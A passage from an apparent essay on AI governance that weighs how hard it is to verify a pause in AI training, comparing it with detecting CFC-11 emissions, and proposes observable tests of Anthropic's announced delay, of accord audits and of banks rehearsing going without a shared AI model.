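Checking is harder for AI than for either of the older cases. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Anyone with the right instruments could detect the breach by measuring the air, without the responsible country's permission, yet it took about six years to come to light. AI laboratories whose progress is only a few months apart could not wait that long to learn of a breach.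 A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Easy checking isn't enough by itself either, as the case of oil shows, since governments have long been able to count the barrels.

### Signs that would favour each side

Anthropic's delay is an early test, because Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January. Davidson's view would gain support if the company extended the delay while a rival moved ahead, and even more if the rival then slowed down too. Critch's view would gain support if Anthropic started training before meeting its own standards and cited competition as the reason. If Anthropic met its standards and started in January as planned, that would be little evidence for either view.

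Another test will come when the accord's auditors find something serious. Davidson should expect the audited company to delay a model and its rivals to accept similar checks. Critch should expect companies to restrict what auditors see, or to move work to countries with looser rules. A law that imposed a 60-day wait on every American developer would show that competing companies can accept a common limit, but not whether China would follow. For that, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on a limit and let each other check it, and the dialogue that began in September has not yet produced such an agreement.

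To learn whether people can stop using AI they depend on, governments would have to rehearse it. A regulator could ask several competing banks to go without the same widely used model for a day, then for a week, and record which services failed and which banks asked for an exemption. If nearly all the banks managed and none lost customers to banks outside the exercise, that would be much better evidence that people could stop in time than any pause in training. If most asked for exemptions, an agreement to stop would probably fail when people needed it, even if every bank had signed it.
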